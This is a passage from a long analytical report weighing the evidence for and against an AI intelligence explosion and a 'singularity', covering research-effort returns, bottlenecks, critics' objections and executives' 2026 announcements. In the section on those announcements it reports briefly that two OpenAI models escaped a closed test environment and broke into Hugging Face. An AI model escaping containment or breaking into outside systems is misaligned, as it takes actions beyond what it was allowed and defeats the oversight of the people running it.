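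These authors have a commercial interest in the subject, because a company that sells AI gains if investors believe its product can do the work of AI researchers. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the June report. By September the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) described a tension between its warnings and its need for investors. According to Parekh, the shares had begun trading by the day Anthropic announced its speed limit, and they rose about 8 percent early that day. None of this makes the claims false, and a call for legal limits could also cost the company money. But most of the evidence is internal data that outsiders cannot check, and some tests used Claude to judge Claude's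 performance.

### The paper of September 2026

A more varied group published a fuller statement of the case on 28 September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft are also authors, and the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that these three signed in a personal capacity. Most of the others work at universities and research institutes, so the paper is not simply a statement by the industry.

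The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It focuses on software, where Forethought calls the process a software feedback loop. A developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The mechanism doesn't require brain-like hardware, although faster hardware of any kind would help.

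Chan and colleagues' central argument is that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. A leading company today employs thousands. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly the running cost of current systems, one company's existing computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The calculation starts from what AI systems cost to run, so it doesn't rely on uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power. The AI workforce would then grow by finding ways to make AI more efficient. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, it would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

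To show that so much extra labour would matter, the paper argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or they worked a tenth as fast. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by a similar amount, because they might all be waiting for the same computers. The paper acknowledges this problem and discusses four frictions that could prevent an explosion.

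The effect of diminishing returns depends on the return to research effort, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when this figure is above 1, because each improvement adds enough effort to make the next one come sooner, and slows when it is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. Their calculation assumes that AI has already automated all the research, that the return stays constant and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

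Shortages of computing power or data could hold back AI that improves AI. The available evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if the experiments researchers use to test new ideas must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict what happens at large scale, but they may miss what matters most. The supply of text on the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

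The authors have less evidence on the two remaining frictions. The first is that some research tasks may resist automation, and the authors know of no data on which ones or how much these would slow the rest. They cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but it includes progress in hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion through software alone. The second is that training a leading model can take three months or more, however skilled its designers are. Developers may get around this by improving a finished model repeatedly or by training more efficiently, but the authors don't know how much either would help.

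They nevertheless conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the evidence so far. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and mention "tentative" extrapolations in which it completes months-long projects by mid-2028. The difference between most and all matters because the calculated tenfold pace applies only after full automation. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to start an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed.

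The strongest part of this case is that AI systems already contribute to AI research and that many copies can work at once. The proportionality thesis has become a question about the return to research effort, which researchers have estimated. Supporters still have to assume that the return stays above 1 as the easier discoveries run out, and that experiments don't need ever more computing power. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would allow much better estimates of the return, and a return well below 1 would be evidence against an explosion.

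Even an explosion in AI software might not produce a singularity. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it became superhuman in general. They also allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. Anthropic similarly concedes that no amount of intelligence can show the effects of taking a drug for decades until decades have passed.

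## The case that the growth assumptions lack support

Chan and colleagues' argument holds only if research stays productive as the easier discoveries run out. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will, and he has written the most thorough defence of the view that a singularity is a coherent idea with too little evidence behind it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), he grants that general intelligence is a meaningful notion and that machines may come close to the human level of it, both of which other critics dispute. He objects to the claims about how fast intelligence would grow after that, and for how long.

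Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract. He also writes in the published paper that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His arguments mostly support the milder wording, because a lack of evidence for rapid growth is a reason for low confidence in it but does not show that it won't happen.

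### What he is arguing against

Thorstad takes his definition from a 2012 essay collection. There, a singularity hypothesis is a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a break in human history. In Thorstad's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, and it must keep growing until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. This is much stricter than this report's definition of "intelligence explosion."

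He uses figures to show how strong the claim is. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

A singularity also requires the growth to last. In an online comment, Thorstad points out that the world's population grew impressively between 1800 and 2000 without producing anything like a black hole's event horizon. In his paper, he notes that the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

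### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, need extraordinary evidence. Since sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual, he thinks its supporters must do more than show that it is possible or offer a few suggestive considerations.

A supporter can answer that steady progress can't be assumed by default either. Once AI does all the research on AI, progress stays steady only if the return to research effort is exactly 1, and we would have to measure it to know whether it is above or below that. This makes some acceleration a fairly ordinary possibility, but it doesn't support Thorstad's strict version of the singularity, in which the acceleration continues until machines are far beyond people.

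### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

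The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts this decline at about 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

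Kurzweil favours evidence like Moore's law, but these figures show that its smooth curve came from a rapidly growing research effort. The curve is therefore not evidence that better chips made the next ones easier to design.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument about the brain in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to make the next advance. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay human-level AI, which they thought would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Language models have since weakened that part of the argument, because developers trained them to write and program without first working out how people do it. Thorstad also concedes that productivity is falling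 partly because researchers have to know so much, and that AI systems are good at handling large stocks of knowledge. He replies that the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make, whether people or AI systems did the research.

The economist Robert Gordon extended this pessimism to the whole economy in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that American living standards rose exceptionally fast between 1870 and 1970 because inventions such as electric light, running water and the car transformed daily life. In his view, those changes could happen only once, and computers have had a narrower effect. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) describes a similar pattern in Bloom and colleagues' work, in which the number of researchers multiplies while productivity growth fluctuates only slightly. This is good evidence that progress slows when human researchers run short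 of easy discoveries, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did the research, because that has never been tried on a large scale.

Supporters of an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that far more researchers will be looking for them. Bloom and colleagues' figures make this reply plausible. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, the period Thorstad cites, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Suppose AI research gets harder at the same rate, and each doubling of AI's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The workforce then grows much faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up.

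Both suppositions could be wrong. AI research may be getting harder faster than chip design did, and twice as many copies of an AI researcher may not do twice as much research. A commenter raised the second problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson had posted *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to the sceptics. The commenter objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. He argued that a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain and develop its own ideas. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would help about as much as a few good colleagues, but thought that a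 company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. They still disagreed about very large numbers of copies, which an intelligence explosion would depend on, and neither had data on the question.

### One slow step

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Following Philippe Aghion and other economists, he argues that the part of the work that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. This is also the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark cite. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of them are spent on something that cannot be sped up, such as waiting for a factory to deliver a chip. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up the other 90 days' work.

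| Speedup of the other work | Days for the whole project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 times |

Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speedup saves less than a day.

Thorstad expects some steps in improving both software and hardware to be slow. Computer scientists have worked on some algorithms for so long that there may be little left to gain. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and supply large amounts of electricity. He accepts that all of this could go faster, but finds it implausible that every part could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

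The tenfold limit applies only as long as the slow step takes ten days. Researchers waiting for a chip will look for ways to do without it, such as running a smaller test on the machines they already have. Even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic, since it would fit two years of progress into less than three months. That is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but not for the kind Thorstad disputes, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude beyond people. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger against the kind Thorstad disputes.

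### Physical limits

Scarce resources or the laws of nature eventually limit growth in the physical world. Thorstad's example is again Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more power, which can overheat the chip. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and at that size quantum effects begin to interfere. He thinks any way of improving AI will meet similar obstacles, and that growth will slow while engineers look for ways around them, if there are any.

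Moravec's stories of engineers who wrongly predicted the end of chip progress are one reason for caution here. More importantly, a limit matters only if it is close, and the laws of physics alone don't set one near human intelligence. By Carlsmith's figures, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about seven million times as much arithmetic per second as is probably enough to match the brain. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and money or electricity could run out long before computers reach that physical limit.

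Physical limits do rule out the infinity in the hyperbolic formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord focuses on the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. He argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once this time could not get any shorter, and he therefore considers a curve with a vertical asymptote somewhat less likely. Thorstad and Ord thus agree that the acceleration would stop. But Thorstad's argument works only if it would stop early, and the limits he describes don't show that it would.

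### More computing power, modest gains

Thorstad also denies that intelligence has kept pace with computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what kind of intelligence they mean.

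This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's habit of measuring intelligence in calculations per second, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points higher about a hundred times as much. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows by the same factor each year, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how good the program would be at designing its successor.

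Kirk-Giannini gives a different answer in the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*. When a company spends extra computing power on copies of an AI researcher, the copies can work on many questions at once instead of trying to answer one question more accurately. This avoids Thorstad's objection only if the research divides into separate tasks. The commenter doubted that it does, because quality matters more than quantity in developing better algorithms. He suggested that asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas may not produce a final idea five times as good.

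### The replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the two leading philosophical arguments overcome these reasons. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence, with the single observation that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important.

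Thorstad objects that this describes a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The Turing example also equates intelligence with a talent for design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. These are good objections to Chalmers's evidence, but they leave open whether the thesis holds for long enough to matter. Recent estimates of the return to research effort are attempts to answer that question.

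Bostrom gave more detail, and Thorstad finds much of it plausible but too modest to support his conclusion. Thorstad says an AI system that read the whole Library of Congress would learn a lot, but people already have that library and it "has only taken us so far". Bostrom's example has held up better than this suggests, because training on enormous amounts of text gave language models a wide range of abilities. But the improvement took years and vast spending, and did not produce superintelligence in one jump. Thorstad thinks other suggestions, such as the idea that a single software insight might be enough, seem to restate the hope without adding evidence.

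Thorstad's most technical objection concerns Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, had been falling. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

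The eighteenfold figure doesn't support that conclusion by itself. The effort needed for each *doubling* of chip density did rise, but Bostrom's equation measures recalcitrance by the effort needed for each added *unit*. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes density about three million times as high, so by the end engineers were adding about three million times as much density a year with 18 times the effort. The recalcitrance of hardware therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's case against Bostrom thus depends on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. This is plausible, but without an agreed scale for intelligence, nobody can say how much more slowly it grows.

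### The missing milestones

Modis goes further than Thorstad and claims that the acceleration is already ending. In 2002 he compiled 28 milestones from 13 sources, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The sooner another milestone followed, the more complexity a milestone must therefore have added. The resulting complexity values fitted an exponential curve about as well as they fitted the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve, but the exponential overestimated the latest value.

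In 2021, Modis reported that five milestones predicted by the exponential curve were missing. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives their predicted dates as 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The bell-shaped curve instead put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078, so Modis concluded that change was about to slow down.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023, with ChatGPT and its competitors, as a milestone comparable to the internet. This single milestone came two years after the last of the five forecast by the exponential curve was due, and ten years before the first forecast by the bell-shaped curve. Both forecasts were wrong, but the exponential one was wrong by more.

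Counting AI as a milestone makes it harder to see a slowdown in Modis's (2026) data. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* lists 14 milestones since people first controlled fire. By its dates, the internet came 46 years after the group containing nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and AI came 28 years after the internet, which is the shortest gap on the list. Modis still fits a curve that peaks at about the present, with the next milestone due around 2050. But his method cannot calculate how much complexity AI has added until that milestone arrives, so the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve.

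The list combines milestones from Modis, Carl Sagan and a Nobel laureate with 25 that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. Modis reasonably calls the approach a heuristic. His count is still a problem for anyone who expects major breakthroughs to arrive on Kurzweil's exponential schedule. But it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion, which would begin when AI took over AI research and wouldn't require any earlier trend to continue.

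### A weaker claim

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to Thorstad by distinguishing a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, with much better arguments for it and less convincing objections. They also defend the strong growth assumptions, using data on machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another assessment of the philosophical criticism, takes a similar middle position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable", but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

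In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad criticizes the retreat to a weak hypothesis, now popular online, that AI will improve until it reaches AGI. This hypothesis doesn't require accelerating growth or machines orders of magnitude beyond people. He says people are free to defend it, but it is "an entirely different claim", and he doesn't want them to use the word "weak" to back out of what they said before.

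He has a point about the history, since Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all described machines far beyond human intelligence. But it makes his paper less relevant to the present debate, because a tenfold speedup that lasted a few years and then ran out would be consistent with his reasons for doubt and still be an enormous event. He acknowledges in the interview that researchers have built mathematical models that challenge his conclusion, though he says critics more often send him other kinds of response.

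Thorstad also declined to predict where AI was heading. He thought people on both sides had made forecasts without good grounds, and that sceptics had helped their opponents by announcing that AI would never do things it then did six months later.

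## The case that the concept is unfit for research

Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions, but other critics reject the whole subject. They say that the word has no settled meaning, that being able to imagine a singularity is no evidence for one, that the idea retells an old religious story, and that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now. These objections are stronger together because if nobody can say what would count as a singularity, no evidence can correct a belief in it, and an appealing story can hold people's attention for decades even if it is wrong.

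### Vagueness, imagination and myth

Grady Booch, a software engineer and historian of computing at IBM, called the term "sufficiently imprecise", and so loaded with history, hopes and fears that people could hardly discuss it rationally. He said this in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, a conversation that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published soon after the release of ChatGPT. Booch was also suspicious of colleagues who had predicted the singularity for 2045 "with alarming precision". Such a prediction is of little use if people disagree about what the singularity is.

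Booch made this complaint even though he believes that the mind is computable and that people will probably build an artificial one, but only after several generations. He made the same complaint about the term "AGI", and Marcus replied that Booch had not fully defined his own terms either. Marcus then gave the definition he had used when he offered Elon Musk a bet: an intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person. The definition still needs a test, but it shows that a vague term can be made more precise. "Singularity" is harder to define precisely because, as Yudkowsky showed, it covers three claims whose strong forms conflict, so a researcher who settles one of them tells the groups concerned with the other two very little.

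The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to visualise a future does not show that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, underwater cities, jet packs for commuters, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which were common in the futuristic fantasies of his childhood but had never arrived.

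Pinker is right that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely, and his point counts against Good's original argument, which described a possible sequence of events without measuring any step in it. His list of failures is weaker evidence, because it omits things that people imagined long in advance and that did happen, such as Moon landings and video calls. A fair count would need a set of predictions collected before anyone knew which would come true. The objection is also weaker now than it was in 2008, because researchers now try to measure some of the steps, such as how much progress additional research effort produces.

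The philosopher John Gray says the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths in which a single event is about to interrupt history and transform the world. Kurzweil's version fits this description best, since he expects people to escape the limitations of their bodies and brains. The journalist Erik Sofge went further in *Popular Science* and called the idea a faith-based initiative with an infusion of science fiction. The futurist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam debated Sofge's charge, and Dvorsky answered that speculative fiction can predict things and that technology could escape people's understanding and control.

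Pinker's list is a good reply to the remark about fiction, but Dvorsky's other answer is better because it concerns what might happen rather than why people believe it. Myths about human flight are much older than aeroplanes, but they were never evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. Likewise, a religious motive for believing in the singularity does not make the belief false. The resemblance to religion does justify extra care, since people who long for rescue or expect doom may accept weak evidence, and may respond to a failed prediction by moving the date instead of giving up the belief.

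### Intelligence as many abilities

Several critics doubt that "more intelligent than people" has a definite meaning. Marcus argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced in some, such as certain kinds of search and pattern recognition, but not in others, such as everyday reasoning about objects and people. He expects machines to become more general and reliable gradually, without any "magic singularity moment".

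Suppose a machine is better than people at nine kinds of intellectual work and worse at a tenth. Whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how much the tenth kind matters, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Good avoided the problem by requiring his machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, which puts it ahead however anyone weights them. But Chalmers's AI++ has to be far more intelligent than the cleverest person, so defining it requires a way to measure differences in intelligence as well as rank them. The same is true of machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people. The objection applies less to an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, which requires AI to get better at AI research, because people can measure the results of that research without a general scale of intelligence.

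Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, add in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026) that intelligence is social. They think the familiar picture of one vast mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the accounting system was, in its effects, more intelligent than he was.

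They also cite an experiment on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before answering it. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out something like a debate, with questions and checks from different points of view. The researchers prompted and amplified this conversational style, and concluded that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when their training rewarded only correct answers. This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but the debate took place inside a single model, so the finding fits one very powerful system as well as it fits a society of them.

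Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". They warn that fear of a single supermind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They would rather governments designed institutions in which people and AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for unfair effects on particular groups.

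Evans and colleagues' argument is much stronger against a solitary machine than against rapid growth. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, also describe a kind of society, in which one company runs millions of AI researchers at once. Those researchers would make discoveries at the same speed whether we called them one mind or millions. Evans and colleagues even say that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in reasoning models and in teams of people and agents. They give no rate of growth that would distinguish an explosion from ordinary progress, so their picture is more plausible than the solitary machine but no easier to test.

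### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun or was close. On 25 July, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that ten years earlier Altman and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had described a gradual transformation in which new abilities become routine, so he did not mean that a sudden break had occurred.

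Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had arrived, and he repeated it in July in reply to a post about recent advances that mentioned the Hugging Face break-in. His reason, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, was that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis was more cautious. By August, when he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI, he had said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", implying that it was still ahead.

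The brothers Patrick and John Collison, who run the payments company Stripe, had economic changes in mind. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, Patrick Collison saw "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. His evidence was that more businesses had joined Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years and that, on average, they were doing better. By late April he was less tentative. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, he recalled opening the company's conference by declaring that it was "day 119 of the singularity".

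Stripe told its investors in an August letter that the singularity had begun on 1 January, according to Primack and Lawler (2026), who obtained the letter for *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. Stripe used the term to mean a major turning point in long-term trends. One of these trends was a sharp rise in the rate at which people start companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. The letter's signatories conceded that "singularity" was "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", as quoted by TechSpot.

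In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic told finance officials in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes the feedback loop he meant, in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those improvements make more capable AI possible. He also presented an extreme scenario in which annual US output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which would require growth of roughly 9 percent a year.

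Other news reports interpret Clark's lecture differently. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays Reuters, defines the singularity as AI development that outpaces human control, and says Clark spoke of growing evidence for it. Yet Clark also said that AI was still under human control, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*. By that definition, he could only have meant that the singularity was approaching.

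### Whether anyone could show them false

The answer depends on the definition, and the definitions that give a clear answer mostly make the announcements false.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What it requires | Whether it had begun in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's threshold | Each year's new computing capacity equals a billion times all human brains combined | No |
| An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it | A machine far better than people at all intellectual work | No, while people remain better at some of it |
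| Full recursive self-improvement | AI designs and builds its successor without people | No |
| Loss of control | AI development outpaces human control | No, by Clark's own account |
| Stripe's turning point | A lasting change in long-term trends, such as new companies | Too early to tell |
| Altman's gradual transformation | New abilities keep arriving while life feels normal | No agreed test |

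Kurzweil's threshold is the easiest to check. On the lowest of the earlier estimates of the brain's computing power, a cluster of 100,000 leading AI chips matches 20 million brains. Reaching his threshold of a billion times the world's eight billion brains would take about 400 billion such clusters.

Clark had already published a forecast that others can check. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he put the chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30 percent by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. His October announcement must therefore have been about something weaker than that, unless he had completely changed his mind in five months.

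If the rate at which new companies form falls back to its old trend, that could count against Stripe's claim. But an ordinary business boom would also raise the rate, so even a lasting increase would not show that anything like Good's or Vinge's singularity had begun.

Altman's version is the hardest to refute. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new ability can serve as another sign that the transformation has arrived, and an uneventful year doesn't count against it, because Altman expects life to feel normal. A long halt in progress would at least show that exponential growth had ended. But Altman also says there is no decisive tipping point, and a single exponential curve gives no reason to prefer 2026 to 2016 as "the moment". Modis made the same point against Kurzweil's "knee". Musk's reason sets the bar too low, since calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic, and Hassabis's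 metaphor doesn't specify how far away the summit is.

Nat Friedman, an investor who now works at Meta, made a more testable claim in the conversation at Stripe's conference. He called the present "the slow part of the singularity", because the people who improve AI models still hold meetings, make mistakes and sleep. He expects progress to speed up when AI does their work. If companies automate most of that work and progress doesn't speed up, he will be wrong. His colleague Daniel Gross admitted that "we don't really know what a singularity is" and couldn't say whether one would push prices up or down.

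Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied directly to Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They say the term has "a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge: machines surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They argue that today's AI does neither.

On self-improvement, critics of the concept point out that a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed when people use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Making a model more capable takes another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. AI systems help with parts of this work, but people start and organise it.

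This is a fair description of a single model, but Good's argument is about successors. A model that never changes can still write better training software for the next one, so fixed parameters do not prevent recursive self-improvement. The role of people is a better objection to Altman's claim that the singularity has already arrived. But that objection depends on how companies worked in 2026, and several are trying to change that.

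Riemer and Peter also argue that "surpass" assumes a single scale on which people and machines can both be ranked. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but fails at things any child can do, so they think the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. But this undermines their claim that the term is precise. If "surpassing human intelligence" has no definite meaning, then on their definition Altman's statement is too unclear to be false. Booch makes this objection, and it applies equally to people who deny that the singularity is here and people who announce it.

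### Doing without the word

Researchers can answer Booch by replacing "singularity" with something measurable that critics can check against evidence. Chan and colleagues ask whether AI will compress years of progress into months or less. Others look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed.

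Some terms used in place of "singularity" are still partly subjective. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until capabilities grow explosively "beyond our comprehension". Someone could time each round of improvement, but people differ in what they find incomprehensible. The interviewers also asked which milestones might indicate a rapid acceleration, which helps make the definition more concrete.

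Researchers who replace the word protect their research but concede much of Booch's point. A finding about the speed of AI research would not show that people will merge with machines, or that nobody can predict what comes next. Announcements like those of 2026 make these claims easy to confuse because the audience hears the same word for all of them.

### High stakes and limited attention

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in 2017 that talk of the singularity was "preposterous" and distracted people from much more pressing problems. He expected people to become extremely dependent on AI tools and worried that they would give the tools more authority than they deserved.

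The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the idea that technology is creating itself. He argues that a society that ignores individual human agency ends up denying people influence and dignity, and he wants an economy in which people earn their own way. Friedman's account of the AI companies partly supports him. It says that the main project at every AI laboratory is to "remove humans from the loop", which means that people are choosing to automate the work and could choose otherwise. This is a good argument against treating the singularity as inevitable, but it is also a reason to study what the companies are trying to do, since people can only make that choice if they understand where the work might lead.

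Supporters of the research reply that the stakes are too high to ignore. Stephen Hawking (2014) compared the prospect of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. He wrote that people would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet were doing more or less that with AI. The comparison shows why it can make sense to prepare for a distant event, but it assumes that the event is coming, which is the point in dispute about the singularity.

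A more careful argument is that the singularity could deserve serious study as a risk even if it will almost certainly never happen. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But the same reasoning could justify studying any imaginable catastrophe with enough victims, and it leaves out whether the research would do any good.

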